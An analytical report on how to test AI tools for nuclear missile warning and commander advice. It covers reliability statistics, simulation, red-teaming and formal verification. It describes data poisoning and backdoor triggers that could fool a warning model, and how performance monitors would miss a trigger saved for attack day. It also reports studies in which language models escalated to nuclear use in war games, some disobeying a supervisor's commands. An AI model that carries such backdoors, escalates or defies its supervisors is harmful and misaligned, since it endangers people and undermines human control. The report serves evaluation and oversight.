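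Assessors can easily give prior evidence too much weight. If an assessor has no earlier opinion and a program runs for 1,000 hours without failure, the simplest analysis gives even odds that it will run for another 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini show that anyone who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, must essentially believe it is that reliable before testing begins. A good track record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program all eight times it has been used, the same sort of analysis gives only a 90% chance that it will do so a ninth time.

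Few assessors can justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the statements that the evidence supports, and then finds the most pessimistic result consistent with them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe a simple version. The assessor states a confidence, θ, that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal, ε. The required limit, b, is less strict. The most pessimistic assumption is that the rate is exactly ε if the developer met the goal and just above b if not. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the tool meets the requirement is then at least:

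θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the developer of the satellite tool aimed for a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required. The number of clean events needed to reach 95% confidence depends heavily on how likely the assessor thinks it is that the developer succeeded.

| Prior confidence that the tool meets the goal | Clean events needed | Years of operation |
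|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 | 57 |
| 50% | 33,000 | 33 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 8 |

Strong prior evidence could therefore save more than twenty years of testing. But an assessor would have to justify the 90%, and much of the usual support for such a figure comes from analysing code. This analysis works poorly on a file of learned weights, as the Air Force's rules on source code show.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how many demands a program must handle before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46 correctly. If the assessor's prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 demands without failure are enough. If the assessor keeps only part of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the program needs between 39,000 and 47,000 demands without failure, or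 between 52,000 and 63,000 with one failure. With some partial priors, a single failure makes the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to learned systems. Salako and Zhao use autonomous vehicles as one example and cite earlier work on classifiers that sort inputs into two groups, as a warning tool does. Even without pessimistic priors, by the 3/n rule, a fleet of vehicles would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles. The fleet would have many more chances to gather data than a warning centre with 1,000 events a year.

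Even a careful safety analysis may be wrong, and the chance of error can matter more than the figure the analysis produces. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) considers a case where nine out of ten newly certified airliner models have the promised rate of one accident in ten million flights, and the tenth has one in a hundred. A passenger who doesn't know which model is which should assume a risk of about one in a thousand. Strigini recommends backup claims, which limit the damage if the main claim is false. If a separate argument showed that even the bad models had no more than one accident in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000. For a fusion tool, a direct feed from each sensor could support a similar backup claim, provided officers have time to look at it.

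### Assumptions that nuclear warning breaks

All of these calculations are valid only if the test events resemble the ones the tool will face, and most also require the events to be independent. Harmless warning events often come in groups. One rocket launch may trigger several sensors, and one weather system may produce dozens of odd reflections. Suppose events come in groups of 20, and the tool gets every event in a group right or every one wrong. A test with no failures on 30,000 events would then count as only 1,500 independent trials, and evaluators could claim a failure rate below 1 in 500 rather than below 1 in 10,000. Faults inside the system can also recur. In June 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD caused a second false alarm three days after the first.

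If an assessor suspects that tests are related, a perfect score may be a bad sign. Salako and Zhao found cases in which some failures would give an assessor more confidence than none. A long run without failures could mean that the software is reliable or that the tests were so alike that they kept checking the same thing. They also found that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence, because good results will eventually reduce that confidence. A program office should therefore set out its other evidence before paying for a long test.

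Events in a crisis may also differ from the peacetime events that make up most of the sample. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a failure rate belongs to a program in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert it into a rate for a different environment. At the usual pace, the satellite tool would see about 38 ambiguous events in a two-week crisis. Evaluators would need about 780 such crises without a false alarm to show, from real crises alone, that the tool met the limit of 1 in 10,000. A random sample of past events also doesn't represent an adversary who chooses inputs to fool the tool.

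The 299 attacks in a sensitivity test have to be largely simulated, because there are no real nuclear attacks to test on. However many of them the system detected, the test would not show whether a real attack would look like the simulated ones.

### How STRATCOM estimates reliability now

STRATCOM already has to estimate the reliability of systems it can't test in war. Its instruction SI 526-01, issued in June 2020, sets rules for testing both nuclear weapons and the procedures for delivering orders to their crews. It does not cover warning sensors. The Nautilus Institute obtained a redacted copy, and its director, Hayes, explains the rules in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026).

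The armed services estimate a weapon's reliability from its initial operational tests, then run further tests each year to see whether reliability has fallen by more than a set amount. STRATCOM distinguishes decline since the previous year from decline over a system's lifetime, which is sensible because several small drops could each go unnoticed. It withheld the required number of tests and the confidence levels, so outsiders cannot check whether the samples are large enough.

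The Air Force simulates the launch of its land-based missiles twice a year, with crews performing every step short of firing. If each exercise counted as one trial, ten years without a failure would support only the claim that the procedure works more than 86% of the time. STRATCOM probably has stronger evidence, because one exercise can produce several results and the instruction also allows data from laboratory tests and training.

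A separate reliability figure measures the chance that a crew receives a valid order and does everything needed to commit a weapon. STRATCOM uses this figure to spot problems and trends but leaves it out of its estimate of whether a weapon will reach its target. Hayes gives a hypothetical example in which a missile is 90% reliable but its crew has only an 85% chance of receiving and acting on the order. Together they would succeed about 77% of the time, so a commander who saw only the 90% figure would be overconfident.

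Hayes gives other reasons to think the official figures may be too high. Each service chooses its own method for calculating the reliability of orders, so the results may not be comparable. Testers sometimes have to check parts of a mission separately because they cannot run it from start to finish. STRATCOM also grades some radio links on peacetime performance, rating 99% connectivity as fully satisfactory and less than 96% as unacceptable. In a nuclear war, explosions would disturb radio signals, aircraft would move out of range and generators would run out of fuel. Hayes draws on Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, who argued in 1987 that connectivity would change too much during an attack for a single probability to mean much.

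The criticism of peacetime figures is persuasive. His broader suggestion, that inflated figures could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons, is much harder to support. He hasn't seen the classified results, and planners may already know that their delivery estimate assumes a valid order has arrived. STRATCOM may also have revised the instruction since 2020.

Some of the instruction's practices would suit a warning tool. The services must record the reason for each test failure and keep enough data for someone else to reproduce their estimates. If they cannot run the required number of tests, they must apply for a waiver and estimate how large a decline the smaller test could still detect. A program office with only 3,000 suitable events could similarly state that even a test with no false positives would not rule out a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit.

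### Comparing the tool with current practice

Supporters of AI can fairly reply that nobody proved the present system to these standards either. No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, but if every year since the Greenland radar's false alarm in 1960 counts as one independent trial, that record shows only that the risk of such a launch is below about 1 in 22 a year. Rejecting a tool because it lacks 3,000 years of test data could mean keeping a worse system. On this view, evaluators should test whether warning officers make fewer mistakes with the new tool than without it.

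Whether a tool reduces overall risk is a much better question than whether it is perfect, and in some fields the answer is easy to find. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk. They are more cautious about alarm systems. A new alarm may differ from the old one in its false alarms, missed alarms, display and demands on operators, so the overall risks are easy to compare only if the new system copies the old one almost perfectly.

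To compare false alarm rates, a program office could run the new tool alongside the present system on the same live events, without letting anyone act on the new tool's output. The useful events are those that only one of the two gets wrong. If both were equally good, each would make about half of these errors. The chance that the present system made all of them would then be 6% with four such events and 3% with five, so the office would need at least five to claim at the usual 95% level that the new tool is better.

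How long evaluators would wait for enough cases depends on how often the present system makes serious mistakes. If these came as often as the threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980, evaluators could have five cases in less than two years. If a serious false alarm now happens once a decade, five would take about 50 years. Recent counts are not public, so a program office would first have to collect them and agree on what qualifies as a mistake. The office could also compare smaller errors, such as false tracks that officers corrected within a minute, but it would need evidence that these errors predict serious ones.

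Missed attacks are harder to compare because live operation includes no real attacks. Evaluators would have to test officers using the present system and officers using the new one on the same simulated attacks, including some during a simulated crisis. A tool that reduced false alarms by being slower to report anything would do very well in the live comparison but could do badly in the simulations.

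The new tool might also make mistakes that the present system never would, and officers have had decades to learn the present system's weaknesses. A tool that makes fewer errors overall could still be more dangerous if they came mostly in crises or affected every command post at once. Evaluators should therefore examine each case in which only the new tool was wrong, even if its total score is good, and check whether the officers' other sources would have exposed the mistake.

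## Producing test evidence without real attacks

To test the satellite tool against its limits, evaluators need about 30,000 harmless events and nearly 3,000 attacks. Nobody has recordings of a nuclear attack, so evaluators have to combine recordings of other events with simulations, exercises, live trials, deliberate attacks on the tool and mathematical proof. They start with the recordings to avoid running expensive trials on a tool that already fails on those.

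### Replaying recorded data

In a replay, evaluators feed stored sensor data to the tool as if it were arriving live, then compare the tool's output with what investigators later established. Recordings contain real noise and gaps that a simulator may leave out. Where the data survive, evaluators can replay past false alarms, such as the one a rocket body caused in 1979. They can also corrupt good recordings on purpose, for example by changing zeros to 2s, as the faulty NORAD chip did, or by delaying the data from one sensor.

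A replay gives misleading results if the tool has already learned from the test recordings. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem for software that helps analysts detect nuclear weapons programmes. Developers normally set aside a random share of their data for the final test, but that share may not represent the important events when they are few and unusual. Developers who keep retesting on the same data also end up fitting their models to it, which inflates the scores.

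Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of the satellite tool, each with a true false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Any one version has about a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 events without a false alarm. If the versions make unrelated errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, and the developer could submit that version and present its clean record as evidence of reliability. To catch this, evaluators can keep a sealed set of events recorded after the developer froze the model. A much worse score on the sealed set would suggest leakage. Evaluators should also put all the images of a launch in either the training data or the test, because a random split would put nearly identical images in both.

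The same paper shows how little a small test can establish. Oak Ridge researchers changed a network that classifies spectrograms (pictures of a signal's frequencies over time) to make it cope better with noise. Its accuracy rose from 84.38% to 87.5% at one noise level and fell from 56.25% to 53.12% at another. Every figure in the results is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that the researchers used only 32 signals at each level. If so, the rise amounted to one more signal classified correctly, and the largest gain, from 25% to 40.62%, amounted to five. These results are weak support for the claim that the method can "greatly enhance" robustness.

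An explanation that looks correct can also mislead evaluators. In the Oak Ridge work, a general image model sometimes highlighted the vertical stripes in a spectrogram that experts expected it to use, but it had labelled the picture "curtains".

### Simulating attacks

Evaluators need to simulate attacks. A physics model can calculate a missile's path and the brightness of its plume, add clouds and sensor noise, and produce data in the format the tool expects. Evaluators can then vary the number of missiles, the launch sites and the weather.

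Aviation offers a precedent for testing a warning system in simulation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) reviews the testing of ACAS X, which warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. Engineers identified close encounters between aircraft in nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They then fitted a statistical model that preserves links between variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. The model draws a starting position for two aircraft and moves them forward step by step. For new types of aircraft with too little data, engineers rely on expert judgement. A simulator for testing attack-warning systems could use recorded data for harmless events, but it would depend heavily on expert judgement to simulate attacks.

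Evaluators can check the simulator by using it to reproduce missile tests that real sensors recorded. They can also train a separate classifier to tell simulated data from recorded data. If the classifier succeeds, the simulated data have a detectable flaw. In a test where all the attacks are simulated and all the harmless events are real, a tool could then get a perfect score just by recognising simulated data. Adding simulated harmless events and recorded launches to the test would expose such a tool. Neither check on the simulator can show that it accurately represents a mass attack or decoys that nobody has seen in flight.

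### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

The simplest way to use a simulator is random sampling, also called Monte Carlo simulation. Evaluators draw events at their real-world frequencies and count the failures. If a tool fails once in a million events, 100 million runs will produce about 100 failures, and that count will typically vary by about 10 either way by chance. Estimating the failure rate to within 10% therefore takes about 100 million runs, far more than the 3 million runs without a failure needed to show that the rate is below one in a million.

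Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous cases more often than they really occur and then correcting for it. Each run receives a weight:

Weight = probability of the case in reality ÷ probability of the case in the simulation

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose sunlight glints off clouds in 1 in 1,000 harmless events. The tool gives a false alarm in 1 in 1,000 of those events and in no other harmless events, so its true false-positive rate is one in a million. The evaluators don't know this, but they suspect that glint causes false alarms, so they include it in half of their 200,000 runs.

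| | With glint | Without glint |
|---|---|---|
| Share of events in reality | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Share of runs in the simulation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Number of runs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| False alarms | 100 | 0 |
| Weight of each run | 0.002 | 1.998 |

The 100 false alarms have a total weight of 0.2. Dividing by 200,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million. The evaluators have about the same precision as before with 500 times fewer runs.

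The method depends on knowing which conditions cause false alarms. Suppose the tool also mistakes falling rocket bodies for missiles, causing a false alarm in 1 in 100,000 events without glint. The true false-positive rate is then about 11 in a million. The 100,000 runs without glint would contain one such false alarm on average, but there is a 37% chance that they would contain none. The evaluators would then still report one in a million, apparently to within 10%, when the true rate was 11 times higher. If one such false alarm did occur, its weight of 1.998 would raise the estimate about elevenfold. A single run with that much influence is a sign that the team has missed a cause and should sample again. Katz and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the sampling over several rounds so that engineers don't have to guess at the start which conditions are dangerous.

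### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that makes a system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) to test prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

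Random numbers in the simulator determined what the pilots did when they weren't following the system's advice. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the simulator was too complicated to control every part directly, so the search program chose the seeds that generate the random numbers. It gave higher scores to sequences in which the pilots' actions were more likely and to those in which the aircraft came closer together. It spent more time on promising sequences while still trying new ones. The search did not require access to the internal workings of ACAS X, so the same approach would work on a neural network that nobody can interpret.

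Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting positions with two aircraft and found near-collisions from 18 of them. Plain random sampling found none in the same computing time. In several of the near-collisions, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilots took to react, so the advice brought them closer together. Searches with three aircraft found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told all three to hold the same vertical speed. The ACAS X developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it.

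They also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, by searching for cases in which only one failed. The search ran from 2,700 starting positions and found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 in which only TCAS did. A warning program could use the same kind of search to look for events that the new tool gets wrong and the present system gets right, without waiting years for them to happen.

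None of these counts is a failure rate. The 18 near-collisions do not mean that ACAS X fails in 18% of encounters, because the researchers chose dangerous starting positions and then steered the simulation towards failure. Developers need examples like these to fix faults, but an official judging whether the tool meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs an estimate from sampling with known weights. Finding no failure would not prove the tool safe either, because the search may have missed one, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

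Both tasks depend on the simulator. In the ACAS X study, the simulated sensors had no noise, and the simulated pilots always followed instructions after a fixed delay. The simulator also left out the effect of early traffic alerts, so some of the sudden manoeuvres it produced are even less likely in reality than it assumed. Estimated rates are sensitive to such assumptions and to the engineers' choice of encounters. Lee and colleagues reproduce official figures for three sets of encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17%, 20% and 54% compared with TCAS. Evaluators of a warning tool should repeat their estimate with several plausible simulators and report the whole range.

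### Exercises and silent running

Exercises can test equipment and procedures that a simulator leaves out. During the development of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. According to Katz and colleagues, these tests were useful for checking the simulators against real flights and revealing performance problems. They were not meant to show that the system was safe enough, since the encounters were few and the aircraft had to stay safely apart. A warning centre could similarly use scheduled missile tests, whose launch time and trajectory it knows. Before each test, evaluators should write down what the simulator predicts the sensors and the tool will do. A wrong prediction would cast doubt on all the simulated results for similar launches.

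A script can make an exercise too easy because the staff know roughly what is coming. Adding unannounced events, with senior officers informed, would show whether the staff's performance depends on knowing what to expect. The team must also keep simulated data away from the live system, as the November 1979 alarm showed.

Next, the program office can run the tool alongside the current system, with nobody acting on its output. Evaluators can compare the two systems' false alarms and check whether the tool copes with months of routine faults, software updates and changes of season. Without this trial, testers may overlook gradual changes. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, warns that dirt on a sensor or an update to its software can slowly degrade a model. A model also cannot reliably recognise when its data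 differ from those it was trained on.

One guide to how long the silent trial should last is the operational evaluation of ACAS Xa, which took nine months. That evaluation was not silent, because it was meant to test the system in airline-type operations with ordinary pilots. It revealed problems in the traffic alerts and the tracking software. In nine months the satellite tool would see about 750 ambiguous events, so even if it produced no false positives, the trial would show only that its false-positive rate was below 1 in 250. To check that the tool can still detect an attack, evaluators could insert recorded launches into its private copy of the data. They should also investigate a sample of events on which both systems agree, since both may be wrong.

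Silent running cannot show how officers would behave if they saw the tool's output. The trial may also take place entirely in peacetime, though recordings from any crisis that did occur would be very valuable.

### Attacking the tool on purpose

The methods described so far mostly treat failures as accidents. An adversary can choose the input most likely to fool the tool, so a low average error rate does not limit the risk from a deliberate attack. Suppose one pattern of heat and movement always causes a false alarm but occurs naturally in only 1 in 10 million harmless events. It would add almost nothing to the tool's average error rate, and a test on 30,000 events would have a 0.3% chance of including it. An adversary who learned to reproduce the pattern could cause a false alarm at will. An adversary could also deceive the satellites and the radars on the same day, in which case multiplying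 their separate error rates would be wrong.

A red team plays the adversary. It could try to disguise a real launch, create signals that look like one, or break into the network and alter data. The National Academies recommend testing against both an adversary who gets past the computer defences and one who uses only camouflage, concealment and deception. They consider attacks that need unimpeded access to a model unlikely to work against a well-protected Air Force system, but they also note that an adversary can alter what the sensors detect without touching the software, and that an attack developed on one model may work on another.

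In data poisoning, an adversary corrupts the examples from which a model learns. The most troublesome kind creates a backdoor that changes the model's behavior only when it receives a particular trigger, and evaluators cannot try every possible trigger. The attacker can leave the labels on the training examples correct, which makes the tampering harder to spot. Missile warning has a further weakness because many of the useful training examples are recordings of foreign launches. Rival governments decide how those missiles fly, so they could influence part of the training data without breaking into any computer system. There is no public evidence that any government has done this, but developers should check whether a few unusual launches have a large effect on the model.

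The National Academies suggest building monitors that detect when a model's performance declines, and testing them by planting a backdoor and triggering it. Such monitors should work against an attack that degrades many results. They would be much less useful against a trigger that an adversary saves for the day of a real attack, because there would be no earlier decline to detect. Giving officers direct sensor feeds would protect better, provided the same deception did not also fool the officers.

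Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks. The National Academies found that such defences are designed for known attacks and don't work against new ones. Greater robustness also often seems to reduce ordinary performance, they found, and researchers had a poor understanding of how attacks affect people working with AI. They recommended extending zero trust, a security approach that repeatedly checks every user, device and data source, to all the Air Force's AI systems. That would make tampering harder but could not stop a rival from conducting a misleading missile test.

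If a red team finds nothing, the tool may be robust or the team may not be very good. The program office can tell the difference by secretly planting weaknesses in a copy of the tool. A team that finds only two of ten planted weaknesses has probably missed real ones as well.

A second chapter of the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) found that nobody below the Air Force's top leaders had enough authority to change how the whole service tested AI, and it called for a senior official with that job. It also noted that the Pentagon's general instruction on testing did not discuss AI. The 2024 manual on operational testing and the 2025 guidebook have since improved the written guidance. But the Pentagon has cut its operational test office, and guidance does not solve the technical problem of defending a model against unfamiliar attacks.

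The National Academies also want designers, testers and users to work together much more closely than on older systems. This seems to conflict with the Air Force's nuclear cross-checks, in which the checkers hide their methods from the developer. A program office could do both if everyone shared the early tests and a separate team kept the final recordings, simulator settings and red-team plans secret.

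### What mathematics can prove about a network

A test covers only the inputs that evaluators try. A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tried. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the problem as:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true

Here f is the network, X is the set of allowed inputs and ψ is the property the network's output must have. A program called a verifier searches X for an input x whose output f(x) lacks that property. If it can show that no such input exists, it has proved that the property holds for every allowed input.

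The difficulty comes from a common type of neuron that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each of these neurons has two cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Verifiers therefore calculate limits on what each layer can produce, but simple limits can be too loose. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron adds them and another subtracts the second from the first, so both results lie between −2 and 2. Adding these results gives twice the first input, so the sum also lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that tracks only the two ranges would calculate that the sum lies between −4 and 4. If the safety limit were 3, the verifier could not confirm that the network was safe, although it was. It would have to use a more precise method or split the input ranges into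 smaller ones and try again.

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, was one of the first systems on which researchers used these methods. Engineers had compressed its large tables of advice into small neural networks. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier verifiers could. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) reports that the verifier's developers used it to prove safety properties of an ACAS Xu prototype's advice. Katz and colleagues give an example of such a property for a collision-avoidance network: if both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below, the network will always advise climbing. Such a proof covers only the network's advice, and whether the aircraft miss each other also depends on the sensors and the pilots.

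ACAS Xu is still a standard benchmark for verifiers. It has ten properties and 45 networks, which make 186 problems because some properties apply to only one network. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, allowed just under two minutes for each problem. The table shows the range of networks in their contest and lists the problems the organisers set, not what the verifiers proved.

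| Network | Parameters | What the verifier must show |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice follows stated rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A tiny change to an image does not change its label |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The same |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 values |

Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof of one property for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 classifiers. The transformers are closer in design to a language model, but researchers made them shallow and narrow so that verification tools could handle them. These transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) also used a transformer with about 76,000 parameters to test a new method. Language models can have billions of parameters, so a complete proof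 about one is far beyond current methods. The range of inputs also matters, since a large network with a very narrow set of inputs may be easier to verify than a small one with a wide set.

A proof can also be wrong in practice. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to a limit may change on different equipment. Verifiers can also contain bugs, and the 2026 contest included problems designed to expose them. Two researchers built the runner-up verifier in two months, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 writing most of the code. A program office should therefore repeat an important proof with a separately developed verifier and test the deployed software on inputs near the limit.

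No verifier can prove that a network will recognise a missile attack, because the proof would need an exact mathematical description of every set of sensor readings that an attack could produce, and no others. Anyone with that description could detect attacks without the network. Developers can prove that the network will keep its answer if a known launch image changes slightly. This is useful against sensor noise, but it does not show that the next launch will look like the recorded one.

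One way around this is to attach an image generator to the network. The 2026 contest included a generator that draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, paired with a network that estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier then works with five understandable inputs instead of thousands of pixels. A missile version could use speed, altitude and cloud cover as its inputs. But the proof would hold only for pictures the generator can draw, so evaluators would again be relying on a simulator.

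Formal proof is more promising for a small fusion network whose inputs are already meaningful numbers. For the contest, Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed networks that estimate how long a component will last. Verifiers have to check, for example, that the networks' estimates stay within an expected range for given inputs. A program office could require proof that the fusion network never reports high confidence when the radar is working, covers the area and has detected nothing. Officers would still have to decide whether the radar was covering the right area.

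## Testing language models and agents that advise commanders

A language model that summarises intelligence or drafts options is harder to score than a missile classifier. Evaluators can check the classifier's answer once someone establishes whether the object was a missile, but there is usually no single correct summary or set of options. Two experienced officers could write different but equally good summaries of the same reports, or recommend different responses to the same crisis. A summary of a missile warning can also mislead even if every sentence is true, for example by leaving out that ground radars had detected nothing.

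The output also changes for reasons unrelated to the facts. Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Slightly rewording the request can also change the answer. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be good.

Agents also use tools and keep a memory, which makes them even harder to test. An agent searches for its own information, so evaluators cannot set its inputs in advance, as they can when they replay sensor data to a classifier.

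The Pentagon is already building such systems. On 25 June 2026 it launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that humans will keep authority over targeting decisions and that the system will undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", though this promise, as worded, sets no pass mark. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be in military decision-making and predictive targeting. The Pentagon has not presented the network as a nuclear system. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project. The Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November, but existing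 programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

### Language models in simulated crises

Most public evidence on how language models advise in a crisis comes from simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the decision-makers of invented nations. Their options ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model generated the consequences. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated early on, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took a violent or nuclear action. The models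 are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1. Some disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not remove the problem. A tool that only writes text cannot launch anything, but the result suggests that a written instruction, such as "never recommend nuclear use", is a weak safeguard by itself.

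Lamparth and colleagues compared models' responses with those of national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive. The study's own wording, as quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), is more cautious: the responses "can be more aggressive", and changes in the scenario affected them significantly.

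A model can also give inconsistent advice about the same crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

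In Payne's own experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 crisis games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models saw verbal descriptions of the actions, but Payne scored each action on a scale from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

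Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows the number of appearances in which each model reached each level, converted from Payne's percentages.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

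GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of six without one. If its advice followed the same pattern, that would be a serious problem in a launch-under-attack decision, which always has a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. None of the three models ever chose one of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

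Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger study with simpler questions. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on crisis escalation and 75 on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country the model advised and adding sentences about the situation. They put each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

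The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in between 8% (ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (GLM-4.7) of their escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and recommendations of nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers. A model's answers to the same prompt often varied between runs. All five answers to an escalation prompt matched only 43% of the time, and on 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

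Some of this disagreement could come from the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled for every run. But the overall preference for any position was small. Each of the five positions received between 17% and 23% of the answers, compared with the 20% expected if order made no difference.

A model can answer consistently and still give bad advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave five matching answers on 72% of escalation prompts, more than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave five matching answers on only 25%, and most of its nuclear answers were to prompts that it also gave non-nuclear answers to. A commander who asked it only once could receive a nuclear recommendation largely by chance.

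The country the model advised made a bigger difference than the added sentences. Across all models, nuclear options made up 31% of the answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option increased the rate by at most eight percentage points. A difference between countries is not necessarily an error, because real nuclear policies differ. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

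### How the design shapes the result

In the two 2026 experiments, GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues but reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 9 of its 14 appearances in Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would use a nuclear weapon at least once in about 28% of games. The rest must come from other differences, such as Payne's models having an opponent that fought back and a contest to win.

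Payne's scoring also affects the totals. His scale places a threat of strategic strikes above the use of tactical weapons, so a model that made the threat without using tactical weapons would apparently still count as having reached tactical use. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars resulted from simulated accidents. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program raised both choices to the maximum. Only Gemini chose strategic war deliberately, and it did so once.

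Multiple-choice questions also distort the results when they leave out an answer that models would choose. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 of those arms-control answers proposed conditional cooperation, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing had left out. In the main experiment, a model that would have proposed conditional cooperation might have counted as uncooperative.

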